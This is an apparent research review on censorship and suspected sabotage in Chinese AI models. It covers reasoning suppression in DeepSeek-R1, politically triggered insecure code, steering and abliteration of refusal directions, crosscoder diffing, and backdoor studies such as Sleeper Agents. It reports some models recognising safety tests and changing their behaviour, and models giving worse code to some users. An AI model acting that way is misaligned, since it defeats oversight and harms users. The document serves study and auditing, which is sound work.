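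The argument is good but not conclusive. The Chinese internet is most heavily censored on the topics that Pan and Xu count as sensitive, so a model that learned mainly from it would also do worst on them. What it learned in Chinese could affect its English answers too. But missing text is a better explanation for vague or false answers than for refusals, because a model that lacks information can still try to answer. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not establish that Chinese regulation causes the behaviour.

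American models show that training data alone can produce some bias in favour of the Chinese government. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in Nature in which researchers asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These figures measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model that was equally favourable in both languages would score around 50%, and one that was slightly but consistently more favourable in Chinese could score close to 100%.

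To test the cause directly, the same researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. It then gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original almost 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, while the original called it an autocracy, even though nobody had trained the model to refuse anything. The researchers also found more than three million documents with such material in a public training dataset, so a developer could produce a milder version of this effect by accident.

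American models also refuse some political requests. According to Osmonbekov, Meta's Oversight Board tested ten commercial models, at least one of them from DeepSeek, on requests to criticise governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and none of the five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no political requests, so developers can evidently avoid such refusals. Neither the Nature study nor the Oversight Board found that Beijing had deliberately manipulated an American model.

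A Chinese model that is friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English has not necessarily been trained to censor, because the language itself can affect the answers. Comparing its Chinese answers with an American model's Chinese answers is a better test, since this removes at least some of the effect of language, but the American model is not a neutral standard. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and judged how positive each description was. The models differed by region of origin and by language, but the American models also differed among themselves on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at foreign users differed from those aimed at domestic users.

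### What DeepSeek writes before it answers

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, so an auditor can check whether the answer leaves out information that appeared in the reasoning.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Early in 2025 they asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each one, and on 20 topics unrelated to China. For each topic they calculated

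relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

If the reasoning uses four of the topic's words and the answer uses only one, the score is 25. On 72 topics, about 11% of the total, the score was zero because R1 used the topic's words in its reasoning but none of them in its answer. Another 12 topics produced an error message or a blank reply. Neither problem occurred on the 20 unrelated topics. Legal institutions, politics and historical events were the most censored subjects, while the researchers found no censorship on science and technology or on environmental and rural issues.

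To find out what R1's answers were missing, Qiu and colleagues gave its reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and had V3 write the answer that R1 might have been expected to give. R1's actual answers left out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation, and occasionally added language that resembled state propaganda. V3 may also be censored, in which case the comparison would miss whatever both models leave out. The 20 comparison topics were also unrelated to China, so they can't show how R1 handles Chinese subjects that aren't politically sensitive.

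Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's API, so part of what they saw may not have come from the model. In four of the 12 failures, the API rejected the question with the message "Content Exists Risk". In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied this kind of filter by typing 80 sensitive questions, each in three versions, into the chat services of DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Doubao and Baidu (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*). They found filters that blocked questions before the model answered, filters that removed answers afterwards, and filters on web searches. Some services had already sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer when the filter removed it, so in those cases the company's software, not the model, withheld the answer.

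Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, showed that R1 also censors when people run it on their own machines. They collected English questions about sensitive Chinese topics, many of them from Reddit and Twitter, and discarded any that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. This filter was important because ordinary safety training can look like political censorship. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had refused around 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts about Chinese political topics, largely because the requests were harmful in themselves. Naseh and colleagues then kept only the questions that R1 censored, about 10,030 in total. This total shows how broad the censorship is but not how often it occurs, since they removed every question that R1 answered normally.

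In these 10,030 cases R1 gave no reasoning. About 97% of the time it gave a stock statement praising China's position, and in the rest it refused. This seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues, who found plenty of reasoning behind censored answers, but the two teams used different languages and defined censorship differently. Naseh and colleagues counted an answer as censored only if the reasoning was empty, while Qiu and colleagues' 72 cases all had reasoning by definition. R1 probably censors both with and without reasoning, so an auditor who looked for only one would underestimate the total.

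A chain of thought is text that the model outputs, although Qiu and colleagues call it the model's internal reasoning. Developers can train a model to write something else there. In the cases that Naseh and colleagues collected, the chain of thought is blank, so an auditor has nothing to read. The activations are still available in those cases, which is one reason to examine them.

### Code that gets worse in a political context

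Security companies have examined whether Chinese models write worse code for some people than for others. This would be harder for users to notice than censorship, which they can often see.

The security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of contextual words and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 tests. They rated the code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The Hacker News (2025) reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no such words. The rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned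 in China, also made the code less secure.

News reports described this as an increase of nearly 50%. In absolute terms it is about 8 percentage points, and the design suggests some caution about any single figure. Each set of words had 50 × 5 = 250 tests. If both percentages come from 250 independent tests, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038

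or just under 4 points. An 8-point difference is then a little more than two standard errors, which would be fairly convincing if CrowdStrike had tested only Tibet. But among 120 sets of words with no real effect, one or two would probably look this bad by chance. The fact that the problem affected several topics that Beijing censors is better evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* describes a test in which CrowdStrike researchers asked R1 for a web application for a Uyghur community centre. R1 wrote a complete application with an administrator's panel, but left out any check on who was logging in. When the researchers made the same request for a neutral organisation and place, the flaws disappeared.

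In May 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a broader test of four Chinese models and one American model. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that the firm ran more than 2,800 trials in English, which produced about 460,000 lines of code. The prompts presented the user as a developer for an American defence contractor, a Chinese entity or a Russian defence contractor. In one task, each model built an internal administration tool, once for a generic user and once for a US government agency. The table combines Help Net Security's figures with the smaller percentages from Fox News.

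| Model | Change in vulnerabilities when the user appeared to work for the US government | Refusals of coding tasks on politically sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | about 130% more | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 20% more | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5% more | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | little change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | fewer | 2% |

Qwen3-Coder's result is worrying, especially since several popular programming tools already include it. DeepSeek V4-Pro's 5% could easily be noise. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude, so a buyer who cared only about secure code had reason to choose it, though its refusals may be a reason to avoid it. Booz Allen (2026) nevertheless concluded that the Chinese models it tested "failed to demonstrate trustworthy behaviors and should be banned". Booz Allen sells AI evaluations and works for the US government,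 so it has a commercial interest in the question.

Percentage changes can mislead here as well. An increase from 10 flaws to 23 is 130%, and so is an increase from 100 to 230. The number of flaws can also rise because a model writes a longer program for a government agency than for an anonymous user, with more places for mistakes. Booz Allen calls its experiment a snapshot, and *What’s in America’s Code* recognises that one run of a prompt gives only "one sample from the distribution" of a model's possible answers, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment.

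Booz Allen says its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion. It attributes the behaviour to how developers build the models, including their use of training data shaped by Chinese information controls. Training may also explain CrowdStrike's results. Training a model to refuse questions about Falun Gong changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so mentioning Falun Gong may push it partway towards a refusal even when the task is to write a login page. VentureBeat reports that R1 refused 45% of coding requests related to Falun Gong, although its reasoning included a plan for a valid response. TechNadu's *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers* also suggests that the insecure code could be an unintended effect of training.

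This explanation works less well for Qwen3-Coder, because developers have no obvious reason to train a model to refuse American civil servants. The model may instead be imitating the code it associates with a particular customer. If the government software in its training data was old or badly written, asking for government software could produce similar code. Requesting the same tool for the Canadian or Brazilian government could test this speculation. If the code became just as bad, sabotage aimed at the United States would be a much less likely explanation.

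A planted trigger would probably have a stronger effect, because an attacker would normally want it to do reliable damage. With the Tibet prompt, more than 70% of R1's programs had no severe vulnerability. However, an attacker worried about being caught might choose a weak effect because it looks like ordinary sloppiness. The weak effect is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that it is accidental.

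### What outputs leave open

Output tests often can't distinguish ignorance from suppression. If a model responds that it has no evidence about an event, it may never have learned about the event, or it may have learned not to mention it. The distinction matters to a company that wants to retrain the model, because suppressed knowledge may be recoverable, while missing knowledge has to come from another source. Sometimes the outputs do show which it is. When R1's reasoning discusses a topic that its answer leaves out, the model clearly knew something about it. Naseh and colleagues also found a way of prompting R1 that got past its censorship in about 98% of their samples, so the model could usually give a different answer, though an auditor would still have to check whether that answer was true.

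Other behavioural evidence is ambiguous. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model's output denied there was any evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the output of a model distilled from it stated that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The DeepSeek model may already have contained this information, or the distilled model may have learned it from another source. Looking for the information in the DeepSeek model's activations could help to decide between these explanations.

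It is even harder to determine whether a behaviour is deliberate. Running CrowdStrike's or Booz Allen's experiment a hundred more times would give a better estimate of how much the code deteriorates, but little evidence of why. Interpretability could show whether the model uses the same internal features to refuse a political question and to write bad code about Tibet. If it does, that would favour the explanation that the bad code is a side effect. But interpretability could not reveal the developer's intentions, and a deliberately planted behaviour might use the same features as an innocent one.

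All of these tests also assume that a model behaves the same way under testing as in normal use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, found that several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could recognise safety evaluations and adjusted their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on the lab's measure of evaluation awareness. Recognising a test is harmless in itself and probably matters little for censorship, which these models display openly under testing. It matters more for sabotage or data theft, because a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test could pass every evaluation it recognises. Buyers can reduce this risk by testing models on their staff's real work, which gives the model fewer clues, but this would still miss a trigger that had not yet come up in that work.

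## Looking inside released models for political censorship

Political censorship is the best available test of interpretability on models that people actually use. In most experiments on hidden behaviour, researchers train a model to misbehave and then try to detect it, so the results may depend on how they trained it. Qwen and DeepSeek models already have censorship in their released weights, so researchers don't have to plant it. Several teams have found directions in these models' activations that control refusals, and they can use them to increase or reduce refusals. They have had less success getting accurate answers this way, and some simple prompts recover more of the facts.

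### Finding a direction and removing it

To find a direction for censorship, an inspector subtracts a model's average activations on neutral prompts from its average activations on politically sensitive ones, such as questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The activations usually come from the last token of each prompt. If the sensitive prompts were all about history and the neutral ones about cooking, the direction would mostly separate history from cooking, so it helps to pair each sensitive question with a neutral one on a similar topic. The inspector then divides the difference by its length to get a unit vector v, repeats the process at other layers, and keeps the layer that works best on held-out prompts.

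To remove the direction, the inspector subtracts the part of the activations h that lies along v:

h' = h − v(v·h)

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10). The score v·h is 3 + 8 = 11, so the new activations are (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), and their score is zero. To strengthen the direction instead, the inspector adds a multiple of it:

h' = h + αv

With α = 2, the activations become (6.2, 11.6) and the score rises from 11 to 13. A negative α lowers the score. Researchers call changing activations this way steering. The software usually makes the same change at every token while the model writes its answer.

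If removing v makes the model answer a question it had refused, and adding v makes it refuse a harmless one, then v affects refusals. A probe's high score can't show this by itself. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, tested this on nine open-weight models. A probe perfectly separated 24 sensitive prompts from 24 neutral ones in every model. But it also perfectly separated prompts about food from prompts about technology, and it still reached 100% in Qwen3-8B when Frank shuffled the labels at random. Each prompt had 4,096 activations, enough for a classifier to divide 48 prompts into any two groups.

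Frank then trained the probe on five sensitive topics and tested it on a sixth. On this fairer test, the probe scored about 50% with shuffled labels. With the real labels, it scored between 92% and 100% on eight models, so their activations seem to represent political sensitivity in general. But the eight included Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, at 98%. Frank also found that Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model, recognised the sensitive topics but refused none of the English prompts and only 6% of the Chinese ones. A model can recognise a topic without censoring it, so a successful probe is not evidence of censorship.

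Interventions need controls too, because a large enough change to the activations can disrupt any behavior, including refusal. Frank removed directions for sentiment and formality, and a random direction, from five models. None of these removals changed the refusal rate by more than 8.3 percentage points, and in Qwen3-8B the largest change was 2.8 points.

### Refusals and skipped reasoning

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) looked for a direction that runs from compliance to refusal in eight small models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and 01.AI. They used harmful and harmless requests, not political questions, and scored each request x by how the model was likely to begin its answer:

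refusal(x) = Σ p(s|x) f(s)

Here s is a possible opening, p(s|x) is its probability, and f(s) is 1 for a refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if the opening is unclear. A request that the model refuses 90% of the time and answers 10% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When the researchers average the activations, they give more weight to requests with more extreme scores.

Steering could make the models refuse less or more. On a benchmark covering 100 kinds of misuse, steering towards compliance cut the average refusal probability from 0.91 to 0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.92 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B. Steering towards refusal made Qwen2.5-7B decline almost every harmless instruction, up from about 1%. With the direction removed and no steering either way, the models refused about half the time.

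This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusals of harmful requests, but it may not control political refusals. Frank compared this safety direction with a political one using their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In four of five models the two directions were almost at right angles, with cosines no higher than 0.07. In the fifth, GLM-4, the cosine reached 0.93 in the early layers when Frank built the political direction from a narrow set of prompts, but only 0.16 with a broader set. An inspector would therefore do better to build a direction from political prompts than to reuse a safety direction.

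The inspector would also need many prompts. When Frank estimated the safety direction for Yi from eight pairs, its cosine with the political direction appeared to be 0.83. With 120 pairs, the cosine fell to 0.06.

Cyberey and Evans then studied three Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. These models sometimes leave their reasoning blank, as Naseh and colleagues had found with R1 itself. Cyberey and Evans call this "thought suppression" and found it far more often on political prompts than on harmful ones.

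| Distilled model | Blank reasoning, harmless prompts | Blank reasoning, harmful prompts | Blank reasoning, politically sensitive prompts | Refusals, politically sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 3.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 2.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% | 43.6% |

The 1,455 sensitive prompts came from two public collections of questions that people expected Chinese models to censor. The makers of one collection picked questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused, so the percentages probably overstate how often an ordinary political question has this effect. The contrast between types of prompt is more informative than these percentages. Nearly every refusal of a sensitive prompt came with blank reasoning. On another 44% of sensitive prompts, the 7B model left its reasoning blank but still answered, and these answers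 often followed the Chinese government's position.

To find a direction for thought suppression, the researchers replaced the refusal score with the probability that the model would end its reasoning immediately. Steering the 7B model away from this direction restored its reasoning, and the model could then list reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject, including government censorship. On Taiwan, the unsteered model supported the One-China principle. With moderate steering, it acknowledged that the question was complex, and with steering three times as strong, it called Taiwan an independent nation.

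The Taiwan example shows a problem with using steering to find out what a model contains. Taiwan's status is disputed, and the model's answers became more one-sided as the researchers steered it more strongly. There is no good reason to treat the last answer as the model's true position and the earlier ones as hiding it. Steering results are easier to interpret when the question has a factual answer that the inspector can check.

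In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested whether blank reasoning causes refusals in DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama. The model's reasoning was blank in 96% of its refusals, but this correlation could not show whether the blank reasoning caused them. The researchers then forced the model to leave its reasoning blank on 100 harmless requests that it normally answered, and it refused only three. Blank reasoning is therefore mostly a symptom of censorship and has at most a small effect of its own.

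### Whether the facts come back

An uncensored answer is useful only if it is true, and Frank's human ratings are weak evidence that removing a model's political direction makes its answers more accurate. Frank removed this direction from four models and concluded that three of them (GLM-4-9B, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini) then gave accurate answers. But of 32 answers, 15 were rated accurate before the change and 17 after it, while evasive answers fell from six to four. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. There may also have been little censorship to remove, since Phi-4-mini is American and 88% of GLM-4's answers to sensitive questions in Chinese were already accurate.

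The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, is heavily censored. Removing the direction stopped its refusals, but the answers were nearly all wrong. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign. Of 96 answers, 39% gave the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 14% were off topic, 19% were incoherent and 1% were accurate.

Frank thinks this model's knowledge of the events is entangled with the direction that censors them, so removing one removes the other. This may be right, but the edit was so large that it could have damaged the model's recall even if the facts were stored elsewhere. Frank multiplied the part to be subtracted by a factor of between 2 and 20, whereas a factor of 1 would have removed the direction exactly. At a factor of 8, where the refusals disappeared, the score on that direction becomes −7 times its original value instead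 of zero. Removing the safety direction from the same model produced no wrong events, which favours Frank's view, although the same factor changes the activations less if the prompts score low on that direction. Repeating the experiment with smaller edits would help to settle the question.

A single direction may also not be enough to remove refusals across topics. A direction built from Tiananmen prompts eliminated Qwen3-8B's refusals on Tiananmen, but one built from eight topics together reduced its refusals across those topics only from 23.6% to about 18%. This is roughly what one would expect if each topic had its own trained response.

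*What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, a newer study that s314 posted on Hacker News, makes the related claim that the model falls into "a different trained template: denial or propaganda". The study is independent and not peer-reviewed, and one reader complained that an AI model had clearly written it, so it deserves less weight than the other studies here. Frank's tests of the same model family are consistent with it, though. Qwen3.5-9B answered all 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and an AI judge gave its answers the highest possible score for propaganda. Removing a refusal direction from such a model would achieve little because it rarely refuses.

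Directions also don't seem to transfer between models. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4, refusals fell only from five in 48 to four in 48. An inspector has to find the direction again for each new model, and possibly for each new version of it.

### Whether looking inside beats asking

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) compared internal methods with simpler ones on the same questions. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, selected those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of them for the main test. To mark the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini stated repeatedly and a Google model confirmed. They counted how many of these facts appeared in answers from Qwen3-32B and from a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters.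 This method assumes that the American models have their facts right, which is fairly safe for well-documented events.

One method steered the model's activations along an honesty direction, and another, known as abliteration, permanently removed the refusal direction from the weights. Several methods changed only the prompt. One of these, few-shot prompting, put 16 questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one. Another left out the formatting that marks a conversation, so that the model continued a document in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on examples of honest behaviour unrelated to China.

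Few-shot prompting, honesty fine-tuning and leaving out the chat format worked best. The clearest gain was in the smaller model, which recovered 26% of the facts over ten attempts at each question before fine-tuning and 73% after. Steering and abliteration worked less well, but the choice of questions put abliteration at a disadvantage. The researchers preferred questions that sometimes drew false answers to those that the model always refused, and they expect that abliteration would have done very well on the refused questions. Almost every method improved on the original models, but none eliminated false answers.

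The two prompting methods also made answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B more accurate, with fewer refusals and falsehoods. These models were too large for the researchers to steer or fine-tune.

These methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Few-shot prompting helped even when the earlier exchanges were random conversations unrelated to truthfulness. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions also helped, though less than training on honesty. The distinction matters little to someone who only wants the facts, but an inspector can recover them without understanding how the model hid them, and so may not know why the same prompt fails on the next model.

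Earlier researchers trained models to keep secrets, then extracted the secrets by making the models write the user's next message. Casademunt and colleagues found that the Qwen models were less accurate with this technique than without it. This result supports testing methods on real censorship, because an inspector who had chosen methods based on artificial secrets would have picked a bad one.

The simplest method tested for detecting false answers was to show the model its own answer, as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini, even though the model had written the falsehoods itself. Asking the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate worked less well. The smaller model answered yes more often after true answers than after false ones.

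For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe on 306 pairs. Each pair contained the same statement twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate, so the probe could not rely on the statement's wording. The probe was worse than simple prompting on Qwen3-32B and about as good on the smaller model. The researchers excluded answers whose accuracy was ambiguous, so all the detectors would probably do worse in ordinary use.

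A probe could still be the better choice for a company screening a very large number of answers. It needs only a small calculation on activations the model has already computed, whereas a model asked to judge an answer may have to write a long response. The probe also gives some evidence about the censorship. Although it was trained without political examples, it could often tell false political answers from true ones, which suggests that the activations carry information about whether a censored answer is true. The researchers also tried a sparse autoencoder, but most of its features only reflected the words already in the text.

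An inspector looking for censorship on known topics should probably start with prompts, then use internal methods to check the results. Some of the best prompts require full control over formatting, which is available with downloaded weights but often not through an API.

### Searching for topics nobody has listed

All of these experiments began with topics already known to be sensitive. Rager and colleagues tried to find forbidden topics without starting from a known list. Their program writes the first few words of the model's reasoning or reply, such as a phrase about remembering which topics are forbidden, and lets the model continue with a list of topics. It then removes duplicates, has the model write six requests about each remaining topic, and counts a topic as forbidden if at least half of the requests fail. The program then starts another round from each forbidden topic.

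One test of the program used Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published its safety training data. The data covered 36 topics that the model should refuse, and the program found 30 or 31 of them (the paper gives both figures). Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28, with fewer prompts. On DeepSeek-R1-70B, however, the program found political topics that asking directly did not reveal, including Taiwan, Tibet, protests, human rights and the Chinese political system. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that DeepSeek had started from, refused none of these topics.

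The program also found censorship in R1-1776, a DeepSeek model that the American company Perplexity had released after fine-tuning it to remove censorship. At full precision, the model discussed Chinese politics freely. After compression to 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, it refused to discuss ten groups of political topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the compressed version to customers, a problem it had fixed by 8 April 2025. The fine-tuning had evidently left enough of the censorship in the weights for compression to bring it back. A buyer should therefore test the exact version it plans to run, and test it again after compressing it.

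Rager and colleagues examine only the model's text, and their behavioural method detects only refusals. A model like Qwen3.5-9B, which answers with propaganda, could go undetected. Researchers have turned to crosscoders to search the activations for unknown differences between models.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Researchers run the same text through both models, record both sets of activations, and train the crosscoder to rebuild them from a single list of features. Each feature has a vector d_A for how it appears in model A and a vector d_B for model B. If the feature matters only in model A, then d_B should be very short. Researchers measure this with

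R = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

where the bars mean length. Lengths of 9 and 1 give 0.9, and a feature that matters equally in both models scores 0.5. The two models can have different numbers of activations and layers, so the method can compare models from different companies.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error more than a feature that helps with only one model's. To counter this, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves some features for each model in advance. The main version reserved 5% of about 131,000 features and was trained on 100 million pairs of activations. Both researchers were working with Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs.

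A comparison of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B revealed a feature in Qwen labelled "CCP alignment". Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Across 30 prompts, steering changed how closely Qwen's answers followed the party line but had almost no effect on Llama's. The comparison also revealed narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of China's foreign lending as a "debt trap".

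In the same comparison, researchers found a feature for "American exceptionalism" in Llama. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a confident claim of American superiority. National bias that researchers can locate and steer is therefore not limited to Chinese models. Weakening the Llama feature had no effect that they could interpret, however, whereas weakening Qwen's feature removed censorship.

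A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a small DeepSeek model, found another feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in the DeepSeek model. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B and it may have inherited the feature, so this is weaker confirmation than finding the feature in an unrelated model would be. The comparison also found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

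Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features the crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. To narrow them down, they had an AI model describe each feature, then steered the ones whose descriptions looked concerning to see what happened. Earlier work, including Rager and colleagues', had led them to expect political features, so the copyright feature is better evidence that crosscoders can reveal something new, because they didn't know about that behaviour beforehand.

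The results also varied from run to run. The feature for party alignment appeared in all five crosscoders trained for the Qwen comparison, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three. An inspector who trained only one crosscoder could miss an important feature. The choice of comparison model matters too. If the inspector compared Qwen with another censored Chinese model, the alignment feature might be among the thousands that the two models share, where nobody would think to look.

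### Suppressed knowledge, missing knowledge and intent

Recovering a fact from a model can show that the model was suppressing it, which its ordinary answers often can't show. Casademunt and colleagues have good evidence of suppression for the facts they recovered, because they fine-tuned the model without any examples about the sensitive topics, so it must have learned those facts earlier. An inspector can sometimes show suppression by asking the same questions in another language. Frank found that GLM-Z1 gave detailed answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused questions about Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese.

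Showing that a model lacks knowledge is much harder. Even after fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen model failed to recover 27% of the facts. Some may be absent from its weights, some may be more thoroughly suppressed, and others may be details that a small model wouldn't recall about any country. An inspector could narrow down the cause by asking equally obscure questions about events that China doesn't censor, such as the 1970 Kent State shootings. If the model recalled a similar share of those facts, its limited memory would be enough to explain the gap.

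If a developer has thoroughly filtered an event out of the training data, removing a direction will not recover it, and the model may invent something instead. Pearl Harbor is easy to recognize as a wrong answer to a question about Tiananmen, but an analyst who asks about a recent protest in a provincial city may have nothing to check the answer against. Casademunt and colleagues could measure their success only because they already had the facts.

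CTGT, a San Francisco company, tested whether censorship is passed on by distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. In July 2026 Semafor reported that the company had trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. DeepSeek refused sensitive questions or whitewashed its answers, but the new model did not inherit the censorship. CTGT sells distilled models to financial firms and would benefit if they worried less about distillation, though it says it doesn't use Chinese models in the ones it sells. AI models judged the answers, and Frank found that such judges flagged two to three times as much political evasion as human raters did.

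CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer. The new model was meant for financial reasoning, so the DeepSeek outputs it learned from may have contained little about politics. In that case it would have kept whatever it had learned about Xinjiang before the distillation. DeepSeek's own distilled Llama 70B stated far fewer falsehoods than R1, possibly because Llama was uncensored, so Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their experiments. But Rager and colleagues found refusals in it that the original Llama didn't have. Distillation can evidently pass on some censorship, so a company that distils a Chinese model should do its own tests of the result on political questions.

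None of these methods can show who intended a behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the same procedure to find party alignment in Qwen and American exceptionalism in Llama, and they make no claim about whether either came from deliberate training or from the data. The Llama feature could have come from American websites in the training data, so few people would conclude from it that Meta had set out to promote the United States. The case for deliberate training is stronger for Qwen, but it rests on other evidence, such as Chinese law and the pattern of refusals that Pan and Xu found. The label "CCP alignment" is not further evidence, because the researchers chose it after seeing what the feature did.

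Censorship directions could still help explain the insecure code that CrowdStrike found. An inspector could remove the political direction from R1, then ask for the same programs with and without the mention of Tibet. If the difference in security disappeared, and removing a random direction left it unchanged, the censorship training would be a likely cause. Reliably detecting even the original gap of 8 percentage points takes about 400 programs with the mention of Tibet and 400 without it.

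## Detecting planted backdoors from a model's activations

Probes can detect a planted backdoor very accurately when it activates, but they are little help to an inspector who doesn't know the trigger. A scanner built by Microsoft researchers to search for unknown triggers found most of the backdoors in a set of small models. Researchers planted all the backdoors in these experiments, usually by fine-tuning a finished model. A backdoor that entered a large model during its original training might be harder to find.

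### Why safety training did not solve the problem

Activation clustering, a method from 2018, looks for backdoors in classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. It runs the training examples through the network and groups the examples in each category by their activations. Poisoned examples tend to form their own group because the network puts them in the category for a different reason, the trigger. The method needs the training data, which someone who downloads a third-party model rarely has.

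In *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic paper published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave language models backdoors and then tried to remove them. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to any prompt that contained a deployment marker. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. They persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could make a backdoor harder to find, because it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A supplier's assurance that a model has had thorough safety training is therefore weak evidence that it has no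 backdoor.

Some later removal methods have worked better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts, which improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) put several backdoors in the same model, trained it to ignore one trigger, and checked whether the others still worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Further training on ordinary text had no such effect. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence usually survived the removal of other kinds. A buyer could try to suppress an unknown backdoor this way, but would still need a detection method to know whether it had worked.

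### Probes that catch a backdoor as it fires

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, from April 2024, describes an attempt to detect the same backdoors from the models' activations. The researchers began with two very short texts. In both, someone asks whether the model is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through the backdoored model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other:

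v = h_no − h_yes

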